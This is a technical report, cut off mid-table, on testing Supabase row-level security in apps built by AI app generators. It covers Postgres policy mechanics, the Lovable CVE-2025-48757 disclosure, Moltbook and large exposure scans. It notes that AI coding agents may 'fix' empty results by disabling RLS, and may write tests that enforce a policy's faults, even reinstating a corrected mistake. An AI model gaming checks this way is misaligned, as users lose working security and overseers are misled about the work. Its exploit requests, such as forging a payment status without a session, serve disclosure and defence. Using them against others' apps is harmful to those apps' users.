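# Testing row-level security in AI-built apps that query a Supabase database from the browser

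## How an app that queries its database from the browser controls access

Row-level security (RLS) is a feature of the Postgres database that controls which rows of a table a database role may read or change. A role is the account under which Postgres runs a statement. If an app has a server that checks every request, RLS is an extra precaution, and many apps don't use it. But many apps made with AI app generators have no such server. These generators, such as Lovable, write a working web app from a plain-language description and often store its data in a Postgres database hosted by Supabase. Code in the visitor's browser then queries the database directly, and only the database's own permissions stop one customer from reading or changing another's records.

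In an app where people share documents within workspaces, a browser might request document 42 from a conventional server. Code on the server looks up the session to identify the user, checks that the user belongs to the document's workspace, and only then queries the database, using a password that never leaves the server. A hostile user can send the server any request, but the database receives only queries that the developer wrote.

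Without an application server, the browser talks to the Data API, a web interface that Supabase generates from the database's structure. Each table in an exposed schema (a named group of tables, usually `public` here) gets an address where a client can read, filter, insert, update and delete rows. The API runs on PostgREST, an open-source web server that translates HTTP requests into SQL and contains no code about workspaces or documents. According to its *Authentication* page, PostgREST verifies who the client is, and all authorization happens in the database.

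So the developer has to write database rules, which Postgres calls policies, for whatever the server's code would have checked. PostgREST's *Overview of Role System*, an older page of the same manual, gives the example of a table of chat messages with a sender and a recipient. Its policy lets users read a message if their name is in either column, and write one only if their name is in the sender column, which prevents them from forging messages from other people. The policy takes two lines of SQL and replaces a fair amount of server code. A filter in the JavaScript or a hidden admin button changes what the page displays but does not protect the data, because anyone can use the browser's developer tools to send the same request without the filter.

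### The example app

Three tables are enough for the document-sharing app.

```sql
create table profiles (
  id    uuid primary key,      -- the user's ID in Supabase Auth
  email text unique,
  plan  text                   -- what the user pays for
);

create table members (
  workspace_id uuid,
  user_id      uuid,
  role         text,           -- the user's standing in the workspace
  primary key (workspace_id, user_id)
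);

create table documents (
  id           uuid primary key default gen_random_uuid(),
  workspace_id uuid,
  owner_id     uuid,
  body         text
);
```

The `role` column in `members` is ordinary app data and has nothing to do with Postgres roles, although the two are easy to confuse. The app's central rule is that a signed-in user may read a document if they are a member of its workspace:

```sql
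alter table documents enable row level security;

create policy "Members read their workspace's documents"
on documents for select
to authenticated
using (
  exists (
    select 1 from members
    where members.workspace_id = documents.workspace_id
      and members.user_id = (select auth.uid())
  )
);
```

Supabase runs signed-in users' requests under the `authenticated` role, and `auth.uid()` returns the ID of the user making the request. Supabase's *Row Level Security* guide compares a policy to a `WHERE` clause that Postgres adds to every query on the table. If the browser requests all documents, Postgres returns only those for which the `exists` condition is true for that user. Writing `(select auth.uid())` instead of `auth.uid()` speeds up the query by letting Postgres evaluate the function once per statement instead of once per row.

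This policy's condition reads `members`, and Postgres runs the condition with the rights of the user who sends the query, according to PostgreSQL's *CREATE POLICY* page. The role `authenticated` therefore needs permission to read `members`. That table should have RLS too, with its own policy that at least lets users see their own memberships, such as `user_id = (select auth.uid())`. If RLS is on and no such policy exists, the subquery returns no rows and users can't see any documents.

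### Keys, roles and tokens

Every request to a Supabase project carries an API key. The key identifies the application, such as a web page or a server, and tells Supabase nothing about the person using it. The publishable key ships inside the browser code, where anyone can read it. The secret key belongs on servers only, since whoever holds it can go past every policy. Supabase's *API keys* page shows how the key and the user's session together determine the Postgres role:

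| Key | User signed in? | Postgres role |
|---|---|---|
| Publishable | No | `anon` |
| Publishable | Yes | `authenticated` |
| Secret | Not applicable | `service_role` |

The older forms of these keys are the anon key and the service_role key, and an app from 2025 may well still use them. Supabase is retiring both, but its pages disagree on the date. *API keys* gives the end of 2026, and *Migrating to publishable and secret API keys* gives early 2027. The name "anon key" can be misleading, because a signed-in user's requests run as `authenticated` even when the app ships that key. The role comes from the user's session, not the key. Supabase Auth, the sign-in service, can also create "anonymous users", who have a session but no permanent account. Their requests run as `authenticated` too.

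The session is a JSON Web Token (JWT), a small signed document that Supabase Auth issues at sign-in and the browser attaches to later requests. It contains the JWT claims: the user ID under the name `sub`, the database role under `role`, an expiry time, and whatever else the project adds. Users can read their own claims, but altering them in the token invalidates the signature. However, users can edit the data behind the `user_metadata` claim through an ordinary call to Supabase Auth, so they could make themselves administrators if a policy looked there for an administrator flag. Only servers can write to `app_metadata`. Claims can also be out of date. If a project keeps a user's teams in `app_metadata` and removes the user from a team, the old token still lists the team until the browser refreshes it. The policy on `documents` looks up membership in a table instead, so a removal takes effect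 with the next request.

### One request, step by step

Suppose that Ada, a signed-in user, opens her workspace. The browser sends something like this:

```
GET /rest/v1/documents?select=id,body&workspace_id=eq.7f3a...
apikey: sb_publishable_...
Authorization: Bearer <Ada's token>
```

PostgREST connects to Postgres under a role named `authenticator`, which can log in and do very little else. It verifies the token's signature and time claims, allowing 30 seconds for differences between clocks. Then it switches to the role named in the token's `role` claim. A request without a user's token runs as `anon`.

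The query itself runs inside a transaction, and PostgREST's *Transactions* page sets out the order of events. PostgREST stores facts about the request, the JWT claims among them, in settings that last as long as the transaction, and then runs the main query. For Ada's request the effect is roughly this:

```sql
begin read only;
set local role authenticated;
set local request.jwt.claims =
  '{"sub": "<Ada''s user ID>", "role": "authenticated"}';
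select id, body from documents where workspace_id = '7f3a...';
commit;
```

GET requests run in a read-only transaction, while POST, PATCH, PUT and DELETE requests run in one that can write. When Postgres evaluates the policy on `documents`, `auth.uid()` reads `sub` from the claims setting and returns it as a user ID, or returns null if the visitor has no session.

A policy like this one uses only two pieces of information about Ada, her role and a line of JSON. Anyone with a direct connection to the database and the right to switch roles can set both by hand and see exactly the rows she would see, so policies can be tested in SQL.

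### Grants first, then policies

Before Postgres applies any policy, it checks whether the current role has a grant, which is permission to perform a given operation on a table. `grant select on documents to authenticated` lets signed-in users read from the table, and RLS policies determine which rows they get. A role without the grant receives error 42501. Even `service_role` needs the grant, although policies never restrict it.

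| Grant for the operation | RLS on the table | What the role can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | On or off | Nothing: error 42501 |
| Present | Off | Every row |
| Present | On, with no policy for this role and command | No row |
| Present | On, with policies | The rows that the policies allow |

PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* chapter demonstrates the two checks in a sample session on a table modelled on a Unix password file. Alice, an ordinary user, tries to read the whole table and gets a permission error, because her grant leaves out the column with the password hashes. When she names only the permitted columns, she gets all three rows. She can change her own real name, but when she tries to change the administrator's, Postgres reports zero rows updated and gives no error. When she tries to set her login shell to a program that the policy does not list, Postgres rejects the new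 row with an error.

On many Supabase projects, grants do almost nothing to limit access. These projects use a default, which Supabase changed in 2026, that gives `anon`, `authenticated` and `service_role` every privilege on each new table in `public`. Creating policies does not revoke these privileges. If nobody has enabled RLS on a table in such a project, anyone with the publishable key can read and write to it, and everyone who has loaded the page has that key.

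Anyone with the key can query the database as `anon`. If the app allows sign-ups, as most do, they can also create an account and query it as `authenticated`, so neither role implies trust. The key is therefore safe to publish only if the grants and policies for both roles allow nothing that a stranger shouldn't be able to do. A good policy doesn't make up for a grant that is too broad, because policies apply to whole rows. For example, a policy that lets users update their own row in `profiles` also lets them set `plan` to the most expensive one, unless the grant restricts which columns they can write or another rule, such as a trigger, prevents it.

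### How Postgres combines policies

A table can have several policies, each for particular commands and roles. If the author names neither, the policy applies to all commands and all roles. Policies come in two kinds. Permissive ones, the default, open access to rows, and restrictive ones narrow it. For a given role and command, let $P_1, \dots, P_m$ be the conditions of the permissive policies that apply and $R_1, \dots, R_n$ those of the restrictive ones. A row $x$ passes if

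$$\big(P_1(x) \lor \dots \lor P_m(x)\big) \land R_1(x) \land \dots \land R_n(x)$$

is true. Null counts as a failure, just as false does, which is why a comparison with `auth.uid()` shuts out a visitor who has no user ID.

Postgres combines a table's permissive policies with "or", so a row must satisfy at least one of them. A table with RLS enabled and no permissive policies therefore denies all access, even if it has restrictive policies with broad conditions. Each additional permissive policy can only widen access. If somebody adds a `using (true)` read policy while debugging and forgets to remove it, every row passes the permissive check, and a permissive membership policy on the same table no longer limits reads.

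Supabase's guide includes a policy that lets users update a profile only if they have signed in with a second factor. Its `as restrictive` clause means that users must satisfy both this policy and the permissive one that requires them to own the profile. Without that clause, the policy would be permissive, and users would need to satisfy only one of the two. Anyone who had signed in with a second factor could then update every profile they can see.

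Each policy has up to two conditions. USING selects the existing rows that a command may touch, and WITH CHECK tests the new or changed row. SELECT and DELETE policies take only USING because they involve only existing rows, while INSERT policies take only WITH CHECK. UPDATE policies can take both, since an update picks an existing row and stores a new version.

If an UPDATE policy has no WITH CHECK clause, Postgres also applies the USING condition to the new version of the row. For example, if the update policy for documents is `using (owner_id = (select auth.uid()))`, Ada can edit her own documents. If she tries to make Ben the owner of one, the new version fails the condition and Postgres raises an error. But the condition doesn't check `workspace_id`, so this policy allows Ada to move her document to any workspace.

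The SELECT policy partly stops her. An update that has to read the table, because it contains a `WHERE` clause or returns the changed row, must satisfy the SELECT policies as well as the UPDATE policies, and Postgres applies the SELECT condition to both the old and new versions of the row. Ada can therefore move the document only to another workspace she belongs to. Whether the app should allow even that is a design decision that can't be derived from the SQL. The same rule explains a common problem in which an update changes nothing even though its UPDATE policy looks right. Without a SELECT policy, an update with a `WHERE` clause finds no rows.

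An upsert inserts a row, or updates it if it already exists. If the existing row fails the USING condition of the UPDATE policies, Postgres raises an error, whereas a plain update would skip the row. In copies of the manual from before late 2025, the table showing which policies apply to which command has gaps for this case. *pgsql* (Rasheed, 2025) announces the documentation change that filled them in.

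### Who and what the policies do not cover

Superusers and roles with the `BYPASSRLS` attribute skip row security. On Supabase, the most important of these here is `service_role`, which the secret key uses. Supabase rejects requests that use a secret key from a browser, which it identifies by the `User-Agent` header, but an attacker who finds the key can use it from any other tool.

A table's owner is normally exempt from row-level security (RLS), as are superusers and roles with BYPASSRLS. Running `alter table documents force row level security` removes only the owner's exemption. Forcing RLS is separate from enabling it, and only enabling it affects requests from the browser, because `anon` and `authenticated` do not normally own the app's tables. Ownership can still affect these requests indirectly, because a view or function that runs with its owner's rights can expose rows that the policies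 would otherwise hide.

Row security does not apply to some operations, no matter who performs them. Only grants control TRUNCATE, which empties a table, and the old Supabase default grants it to `anon`. (The Data API has no request that truncates a table, so a client would need another route, such as a database function.) Postgres also ignores policies when it enforces unique constraints and foreign keys. In the example app, `profiles.email` is unique, so a user who can insert a profile but cannot read other people's can still try an address and learn from the error that it is already registered.

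PostgreSQL's manual also describes a timing problem in policies that look up rights in another table, as the one on `documents` does. In a single transaction, an administrator lowers Mallory's privileges and writes a secret into a row. Before the transaction commits, Mallory runs a query that reads and locks that row. Her query waits for the commit and then returns the new text, because the policy still checks her old privileges. This can happen only during a short interval, and a test that runs in one transaction cannot reproduce it.

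### Why the app looks the same with RLS off

Suppose nobody ran the `enable row level security` line. Ada, who is building the app, signs in and opens her workspace. The browser requests documents with her `workspace_id`, the Data API returns her three documents, and the page lists them. With RLS on, the same request would return the same three documents, because the filter in the browser's query already excludes every row the policy would block. Ada could also invite Ben, give him his own workspace, sign in as him and find only his documents there. This would show that the filter works, but not whether RLS is on.

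The difference appears only with a request that the app never sends:

```
GET /rest/v1/documents?select=workspace_id,owner_id,body
apikey: sb_publishable_...
```

With RLS off and the old default grants in place, a stranger's request with no filter and no token returns every document in every workspace. The same stranger could also rewrite or erase those documents with a PATCH or DELETE request.

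Ada may not correct this impression by looking at the database either. Postgres accepts policies on a table whose RLS is off but does not enforce them, so she can read a list of sensible policies that have no effect. If she tries a query in the Supabase dashboard's SQL editor, it normally runs as `postgres`, a role that the policies do not restrict, so she sees every row whether RLS is on or off.

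The opposite mistake, enabling RLS without writing a policy, is easy to notice because every list in the app immediately goes empty. A person or AI agent who judges the app by whether it works will fix that within minutes. The quickest fixes are to switch RLS off again or to add a policy that is true for every row. Either one brings the documents back, and the app then looks the same on screen as it would after a correct fix.

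## What went wrong in deployed apps: the Lovable disclosures and later scans

On 20 March 2025 Matt Palmer looked at the network traffic of Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turned LinkedIn profiles into personal web pages. He edited one of the page's database queries to make a kind of request that the app itself never sends. The request needed no password, and the Data API returned the whole `users` table, including the email addresses of about 500 people.

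As Palmer recounts in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, he reported the leak in a reply to Lovable's account on X. Lovable denied it, then deleted its posts and the site, Linkable, which later came back with a $2 fee. Palmer had at first blamed the exposed API key, before he realised that Supabase intends that key to be public and that the table had no RLS.

### The scan of Lovable's showcase

Palmer and a colleague, Kody Low, wanted to know whether Linkable was an exception, so they tested projects from Lovable Launched, a showcase of work made with the tool. They got the list of projects by altering a query to the showcase's own database, which also lacked RLS. Their script opened each project's homepage, recorded its requests to outside services, and repeated each request with the query changed to ask for all the data. By 21 March it had gone through 1,645 projects. Palmer counted 303 endpoints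 (addresses that receive requests) with inadequate protection, in 170 of the projects (10.3%).

That figure could be too low or too high. The script never signed in or went past the homepage, so it missed every table that only the inner pages use. But some open tables are meant to be public, such as a showcase's list of projects. A table can also answer a request for all rows while RLS is on. Palmer doesn't explain how the script distinguished leaks from tables that were public on purpose.

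He does publish six of the endpoints with the project names removed. Three are tables, named `users`, `transactions` and `subscriptions`, and it is hard to think of a good reason to show any of them to strangers. The other three are functions that return credentials for outside services: a Google Maps token, a key for Google's Gemini models and a token for eBay. One of them is a database function, which the browser calls through the Data API, and two are Edge Functions, small server programs that run on Supabase. (The Maps token may be harmless, since web pages often need one in the browser.)

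Table policies may not stop these functions from leaking secrets. If a function reads the Gemini key from the server's settings and returns it to any caller, a stranger can get the key even if every table has a correct policy. Palmer's advisory, *CVE-2025-48757*, recommends that owners keep such keys in server-side storage and add an authorization check to any function that returns sensitive information.

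### From the first email to the CVE

Palmer emailed Lovable on 21 March, and Lovable confirmed receipt three days later. By his account, it did not respond further. On 14 April, a Palantir engineer who had independently found the same weakness posted about it publicly and showed that he could extract people's debts, home addresses and API keys. The same day, Palmer's side sent Lovable and Supabase formal notice that they would publish in 45 days.

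On 24 April Lovable released version 2.0 of its product with a security scan, which in Palmer's view gave false comfort because it checked only whether a table had any policy at all. On 29 May he published the flaw as CVE-2025-48757. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public register in which security flaws get their reference numbers. (Some later news reports call the discoverer Matt Turner. They mean Palmer.)

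The published record describes an insufficient RLS policy in Lovable, up to 15 April 2025, that lets remote attackers without an account read or write arbitrary tables of the generated sites. *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), the catalogue entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), lists a severity of 9.3 out of 10. Palmer's scan had found a problem in about one project in ten, and his advisory limits the attack to projects with tables that lack suitable policies. Someone who read only the published description might wrongly conclude that every Lovable site was open.

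The advisory is inconsistent about whether a fix exists. Its timeline lists a patch release on 24 April, the date of Lovable 2.0, but its section on patches lists none. The inconsistency is understandable, because this flaw couldn't be fixed like one in an ordinary program, where users install a corrected version. It was in the settings of many separate databases, each belonging to a different customer. Improving the generator doesn't correct databases it has already set up, so someone has to correct each one.

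### The retest of 24 May

Five days before publication, Palmer tested Linkable again. It was now a paid site that a Lovable employee maintained, and its data had moved to a table named `website_generation`. The database seemed to apply RLS when Palmer sent requests with a signed-in user's token, but it returned everything when he removed the `Authorization` header.

He could write as well. A request roughly like this one added a row:

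```
POST /rest/v1/website_generation
apikey: <the site's public key>

{"email": "...", "linkedin_url": "...", "payment_status": "paid"}
```

Palmer had bypassed the site's Stripe checkout without paying, by writing the payment result directly into the table.

Without the header, the request ran as `anon` instead of `authenticated`, but that doesn't explain why `anon` had access. RLS is on or off for a whole table, not for individual roles, so if it was on, a policy must have given `anon` access. That policy can't have been a plain `using (true)` for all roles, because signed-in users would then have had access too.

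Palmer didn't publish the policies, so the cause remains a guess. A pair like this would produce what he saw:

```sql
create policy "Users manage their own sites"
on website_generation for all
to authenticated
using (created_by = (select auth.uid()));

create policy "Visitors can order a site"
on website_generation for all
to anon
using (true);
```

Whoever wrote the second policy may have wanted only to let people order a website before they had an account. The `created_by` field is empty in the two customers' rows that Palmer reproduces, which would fit that design. But `for all` covers reading, changing and deleting as well as inserting, and `using (true)` sets no limit on which rows or what values. Another possible explanation doesn't involve policies. If RLS was off and someone had revoked the grants to `authenticated` but not those to `anon`, signed-in requests would fail and signed-out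 requests would succeed.

Whatever the cause, the retest shows that a visitor with no session can have access that a signed-in user lacks. Postgres doesn't rank the roles `anon` and `authenticated`. Each has its own grants, and a policy written for one has no effect on the other. Most people assume that a visitor can do less than a user and a user less than an administrator, so a tester who has seen the database refuse a signed-in stranger may see no need to test without a session. An attacker who is refused while signed in can sign out and try again.

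A policy that ties every row to its owner would have prevented the leak, but it would not have stopped a customer from forging a payment by marking her own order as paid. The `plan` column in the example app has the same weakness. If the app takes a stored value as proof that something happened elsewhere, such as a payment, users must not be able to write that value even in their own rows. The CVE score doesn't reflect this risk well, because it assumes a high impact on confidentiality but only a low one on data integrity, according to CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), a copy of the record in Croatia's national catalogue.

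### Who is responsible

Lovable disputes the CVE on the grounds that every customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own application's data, according to a note in the current record. Lovable probably raised this objection after publication. The Croatian copy, dated 30 May 2025, doesn't include it, but the record had the tag "disputed" by 21 August, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-48757*, an entry in another public vulnerability database.

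Lovable's position has some merit. Only an app's owner knows whether its guest list is meant to be public, and nobody holds a database vendor liable for every careless query a customer writes. When another firm published a scan of Lovable projects in 2026, Lovable responded that the problem was a broader one with database setup that affected Supabase users. Supabase's chief information security officer, Bil Harmer, similarly told TechCrunch that Supabase projects are "secure by default", that security is a shared responsibility, and that customers control how they configure their projects, according to Infobae's *Hallan 16 mil bases de datos de Supabase que exponen contraseñas, direcciones* (2026).

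Palmer replies that the customer never configured anything. A person describes an app in plain language, Lovable writes the code that queries the database from the browser, and the person may never have heard of RLS. He thinks companies that sell tools to people without technical training should make the default settings safe, and should not leave security entirely to users or blame them when it fails. Palmer has an interest here because his employer, Replit, also offers an AI app generator, though he named Replit in his first email to Lovable. His finding about Linkable stands whatever his motives were, because Lovable could check it. His claim that Lovable has "systemic" flaws is more open to doubt.

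Much of the dispute goes away if one separates the default from the rule. The default applies to a new table before anyone has thought about access, and a platform can close every new table without knowing anything about the app. Supabase did this for tables that people create by hand in its dashboard. But Clubic's *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* reports that on 25 September 2026 tables created by a program still didn't get RLS automatically. Coding agents mostly create tables this way, so "secure by default" didn't apply to most of the tables they made.

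Supabase has begun to close that gap with a second default. Since 30 May 2026 it has been phasing in a rule that new tables in `public` get no automatic grants for the Data API, starting with new projects. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ собрал приложение, но забыл закрыть базу*, reports that existing projects are to follow on 30 October 2026, and that existing tables will keep their old grants. Tables in apps built in 2025 will therefore keep those grants until someone changes them.

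No default can decide who may read the guest list, so Lovable is right that the customer has to. That is a weaker excuse for Linkable, which had a maintainer from Lovable. In May 2025, strangers could still write to one of the site's tables, even though the maintainer had had two months' warning and the table seemed to have RLS. Expertise and attention weren't enough without a test that tried the request from the outside.

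### Moltbook and the exam app

Two cases from early 2026 resemble the two states of Linkable. The first, Moltbook, was a Reddit-style social network for AI agents whose developer had an AI write all the code. It quickly drew a lot of press. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, browsed it as ordinary users and within minutes found a Supabase key in the page's JavaScript. The key let them read and write every table in the production database.

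Moltbook repeated Linkable's mistake of March 2025 about ten months later, on a much larger site. Its database had no RLS behind the public key. Strangers could read 35,000 email addresses, private messages between agents, and 1.5 million tokens for signing in to the site's API, according to TechRadar's *AI agent social media network Moltbook is a security disaster*. Wiz reported the exposure to the Moltbook team, which secured the database within hours.

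Unlike a stolen email address, a stolen token usually lets an attacker act as the account it belongs to, so a table that leaks tokens can give an attacker write access even where the database itself allows only reads. Attackers didn't need tokens to write to Moltbook's tables, because anyone could write to them.

The other case is an app for writing exam questions and managing grades that exposed over 18,000 users, including students and teachers at well-known American universities. It was listed on Lovable's Discover page, where it had over 100,000 views. Taimur Khan, a technology entrepreneur, reported 16 flaws in February 2026 and rated six of them critical. These details come from *Supabase and Lovable*, a blog summary by Rankiteo, a company that aggregates such incidents, so some caution is warranted.

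By that account the AI had written an access check the wrong way round. It blocked legitimate users and let in people who hadn't signed in, and they could delete accounts, change grades and extract administrators' email addresses. A slip of this sort is small on the page. In a database function it could look like this:

```sql
-- meant to turn away visitors who have not signed in
if auth.uid() is not null then
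  raise exception 'Not allowed';
end if;
```

One stray `not` reverses the meaning. It is a little odd that an app that refused its own users had so many of them, so perhaps the faulty function guarded only some operations. If so, someone clicking through the app might have seen an occasional error and taken it for an unrelated bug.

A careless test would miss the fault in this function. A tester who signs in as a student and tries to change another student's grade gets an error, but so does every other signed-in user, including the teacher. To find the fault, the tester has to check that the teacher can change the grade or that a visitor without a session can't, and ideally a test suite checks both.

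### What the scans counted

Single cases show how an app can fail, but they don't show whether such failures are common. Two security firms published large scans of apps in the autumn of 2026.

UpGuard started with about 300,000 domains that appeared to use Supabase. Its researchers drew them from BuiltWith, a service that catalogues the technology behind websites, and from the JavaScript files of sites in Google's Chrome UX Report. They took each project's address and public key from the site's code and tried to read a table named `users`. Antipov explains that if no such table existed, the API's error message sometimes included the name of another one. The researchers found 16,326 databases with at least one table that anyone could read.

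UpGuard mostly examined the names of tables and columns rather than the data inside. In more than half of the databases, these names suggested personal information. A smaller share had columns for passwords or authentication tokens, and a few seemed to have columns for payment cards. Because a column named `email` may be empty or full of test entries, UpGuard opened several databases to check whether the records were real.

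An Indian platform for adult content exposed the data of 65,467 users, including passport and driving licence numbers, and more than 100,000 private messages. A Canadian immigration service had stored 884 passwords in plain text. The database of an African country's consulate in France held records of 25,000 people, and Infobae reports that these showed which emergency housing each person lived in. Fraudsters used a farm of virtual SIM cards in the Philippines to receive verification codes. Its database contained over 100,000 text messages, including some between ride-hailing drivers and passengers who had nothing to do with the fraud and had never used the app that leaked their messages.

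It is uncertain how many of the 16,326 databases belong to AI-built apps. Clubic quotes UpGuard's researchers as calling AI coding agents the common factor among these sites. But Origo's *Több mint 16 ezer adatbázis maradt nyitva* (2026) reports that the researchers also stress that the results don't show that AI built all of the affected systems. The second statement fits the method better, because UpGuard selected sites by their database provider, not by who or what wrote the code.

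Crissy Field, a German security firm, scanned only Lovable projects. It took 159,041 of them from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found that 34,545 ran on Supabase. Its researchers sent only read requests, using the key that each site gives to every visitor. Of the Supabase projects, 24,664 returned database records, and on 7,403 sites the records included email addresses, according to Cybernews' *Apps built on Lovable AI expose passport details and 200,000 chat messages*. The serious leaks included over 1,000 passport records from one service provider, and more than 200,000 chat messages and 80,000 user profiles from a lifestyle forum.

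| Scan | What the researchers tested | Request, always without a session | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palmer, March 2025 | 1,645 projects in Lovable's showcase | The homepage's own requests, changed to ask for all data | Projects with an endpoint that Palmer judged inadequately protected | 170 |
| UpGuard, September 2026 | About 300,000 domains with signs of Supabase | A read of `users`, or of a table that the API suggested | Databases with a readable table | 16,326 |
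| Crissy Field, autumn 2026 | 34,545 Lovable projects that ran on Supabase | Reads with the site's public key | Sites with readable email addresses | 7,403 |

Percentages from these scans are not directly comparable because their denominators differ. Palmer's result comes to 10.3%. UpGuard's is about 5.4% if databases are divided by domains, but several domains can share one database, and some domains may not have had a working one. Depending on the denominator, Crissy Field's 7,403 sites are 4.7% of all the Lovable projects in its collection, 21% of those on Supabase, or 30% of those that returned any records.

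These scans can't establish a trend, because no two of them used the same kind of sample, sent the same request and counted the same thing. The problem appears to have halved if one compares 10.3% in March 2025 with 5.4% in September 2026, but to have grown sevenfold if the second figure is instead the 71% of Supabase projects (24,664) that returned records.

The 71% figure is also the easiest to misread, because a scanner outside the app can detect that a table is readable but not whether its owner wanted it to be. An app that shows visitors a restaurant's menu, blog posts, opening hours or a shop's products from its database has to let `anon` read those records, so the figure is not necessarily as devastating as Cybernews presents it. Readable email addresses are a better sign of trouble, but a club may list its committee's addresses on purpose, so 7,403 is the number of sites worth checking,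 not of confirmed leaks.

The scans also miss some unprotected tables. UpGuard's probe would miss a database whose only open table had a name like `invoices`, unless the API suggested that name. An unprotected table that has no rows returns an empty list, just as a table does when its policies hide every row, so a new app could pass such a scan shortly before its first customers arrive.

In a much smaller scan, Modern Pentest, which sells penetration tests, found that 28% of 107 Y Combinator start-ups that had built with Lovable exposed personal data, according to Clubic. These start-ups are a fairly unusual group. The owner of a particular app learns little from any of these rates. The individual cases are more useful because each is a specific failure that owners can test for in their own databases.

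### The failures that a test suite must catch

Transferred to the document-sharing app, the failures look like this:

| Failure | Where it occurred | What would happen in the example app |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing limits what a visitor reads | Linkable in March 2025, Moltbook | A stranger downloads every document |
| A visitor can do more than a signed-in user | Linkable in May 2025 | Ada sees only her workspace's documents until she signs out, and then sees all of them |
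| A stranger can write | Linkable in May 2025, Moltbook | Someone without an account rewrites or deletes documents |
| A client can set a value that only the server should set | Linkable's `payment_status` | Ada moves her own profile to the most expensive plan |
| A check admits the wrong people | The exam app, by Khan's account | Members can't open their documents, and outsiders can |
| RLS is on, but a rule is too broad | Some of the databases that UpGuard found | A policy exists for every table, and strangers can still read `profiles` |
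| A function returns a secret | Projects in Lovable's showcase | A visitor calls a function and receives the app's Gemini key |

The table doesn't include the failure that matters most to an app with paying customers, in which Ben, who has an ordinary account, reads documents from a workspace he doesn't belong to. None of the scans could have found it, because all of them were run without signing in. Palmer warned that signed-in sessions on the sites he scanned might expose even more sensitive data, and his advisory tells owners to test whether one user can access another's private records. Outside researchers have good reasons not to run this test, since they would have to create accounts on thousands of other people's sites and try to access their customers' data. An app's owner can run it with two test accounts, which take a minute to create.

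## Deciding who may read and change what

If Ben signs in and the database sends him one of Ada's documents, that may be a leak, or Ada may have wanted every customer to read it. A tester can't tell which from the SQL. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) describes a web route that checks that the caller has logged in and then returns whichever invoice the caller asks for. This is a serious flaw if each invoice belongs to one account, but the same code is correct in an app whose users share their invoices.

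*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) points out that "user A can read user B's record" is a defect only if somebody has decided that A shouldn't. Many other bugs can be recognized without knowing about any such decision. For example, a program that writes past the end of its memory usually crashes. Ada therefore needs a statement of who may do what before she tests anything, and she can't get it from the policies.

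### Why the policies can't supply the expected results

Suppose an AI agent wrote the read policy on `documents` and left out the line that compares workspaces:

```sql
using (
  exists (
    select 1 from members
    where members.user_id = (select auth.uid())
  )
)
```

Ada asks the agent to test its work, so it reads the policy's condition and writes two tests. In the first, a user who belongs to some workspace reads a document. In the second, a user who belongs to none gets nothing. Both tests pass, but Ben can read every document in the app because he belongs to a workspace of his own. If somebody later corrects the policy, the first test may fail, and an agent that relies on the test may put the mistake back.

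LLMs often leave ownership conditions out of access rules. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) evaluated policies in Rego, a language for access rules. When an LLM wrote the policies directly, 60% of those that needed an ownership condition lacked one. In one pattern of error, a rule meant for "the assigned nurse" gave every nurse access.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, planted faults in 145 past changes to three Python libraries and had an LLM write tests from the faulty code. Depending on the library, 8% to 17% of the tests enforced the fault, meaning they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. The libraries have nothing to do with access control, so these rates may not apply to row-level security tests. The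 procedure also favoured tests that agreed with the code, because the LLM revised each test until the test passed or the attempts ran out. But asking a coding agent for a passing test suite encourages the same behaviour.

LLMs seem to write better expected test results when they can't see the code. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026), five models wrote expected results for ten real Java bugs from plain-language requirements alone, and their answers agreed more closely with the requirements than with the code. Ten bugs is a small sample, but the result fits *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024), where a model became worse at recognising correct assertions if the code it saw was buggy.

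Supabase's guide sensibly recommends testing both allowed and forbidden operations on every table. For shared tables, though, it says to check that a member can perform the operations "its policies allow", which takes the expected result from the same policies being tested.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on web security, recommends an authorization matrix in its *Authorization Testing Automation Cheat Sheet*. This report calls it an access matrix. It is a file that people can read and programs can process, and it should be as independent as possible of how the developers built the app. The tests take their expected results from it. The matrix can also be wrong, so a failed test shows only that the matrix and the database don't match, and Ada has to decide which one to correct.

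### Getting the rules from a maker who never wrote them

Ada has never written such a file, and asking her for an access policy probably won't produce one. Monteiro and Das (2026), in *Sketch-Based Access Control*, asked 14 people to set access rules for devices in a simulated smart office. Participants struggled both to decide on the rules and to express them. One said that who should share which data "isn't really a thing I commonly think about". Prompt cards and examples helped, so the researchers built a tool in which users first specify what needs protecting, who needs access to it, what each person may do and when.

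The same approach works for a database table if the questions avoid database vocabulary:

| Question | Ada's answer for `documents` |
|---|---|
| Who may see this row? | Everyone in its workspace |
| Who may create one, and in whose name? | Any member, in their own name |
| Who may change it, and which fields? | Its owner may change the text, and an admin may change the text or the owner |
| Who may delete it? | An admin |
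| When do these rights end? | As soon as the person leaves the workspace |
| Is that everybody? | Yes, nobody else gets anything |

It is easy to forget to check whether a list of who has access is complete. "Members can read documents" doesn't rule out access for other people. AutoCedar, a system that writes access policies from plain-language requirements, prompts a reviewer to say whether a list is complete if the requirements don't make that clear. It then derives the minimum access the policy must allow and the maximum it may allow. An access test suite needs to check both limits, since a policy that refuses everyone would satisfy the maximum.

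Small scenarios help with cases that Ada hasn't thought about. For example, if Cara wants to leave the workspace, Ada has to decide whether Cara can remove herself or an admin must do it. Ada decides that only admins can remove people. The opposite rule would have been just as reasonable, and a tester couldn't determine from the schema which one she had chosen.

Ada's prompts to the app generator, which predate the policies, are another source. A tutorial by Draftbit, which makes an AI app builder, suggests a prompt under which users can read, add, edit and delete only their own tasks, and can change only a task's title and "done" status. This covers most of the questions for one table. An AI agent can draft the matrix from such prompts and a list of tables, as long as it doesn't see the policies and Ada confirms each answer.

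### Choosing the principals

A principal is a kind of user whose rights differ from another's. The example app needs five:

| Principal | Test account | Postgres role | Rows in `members` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor without a session | None | `anon` | None |
| Stranger who has just signed up | Dan | `authenticated` | None |
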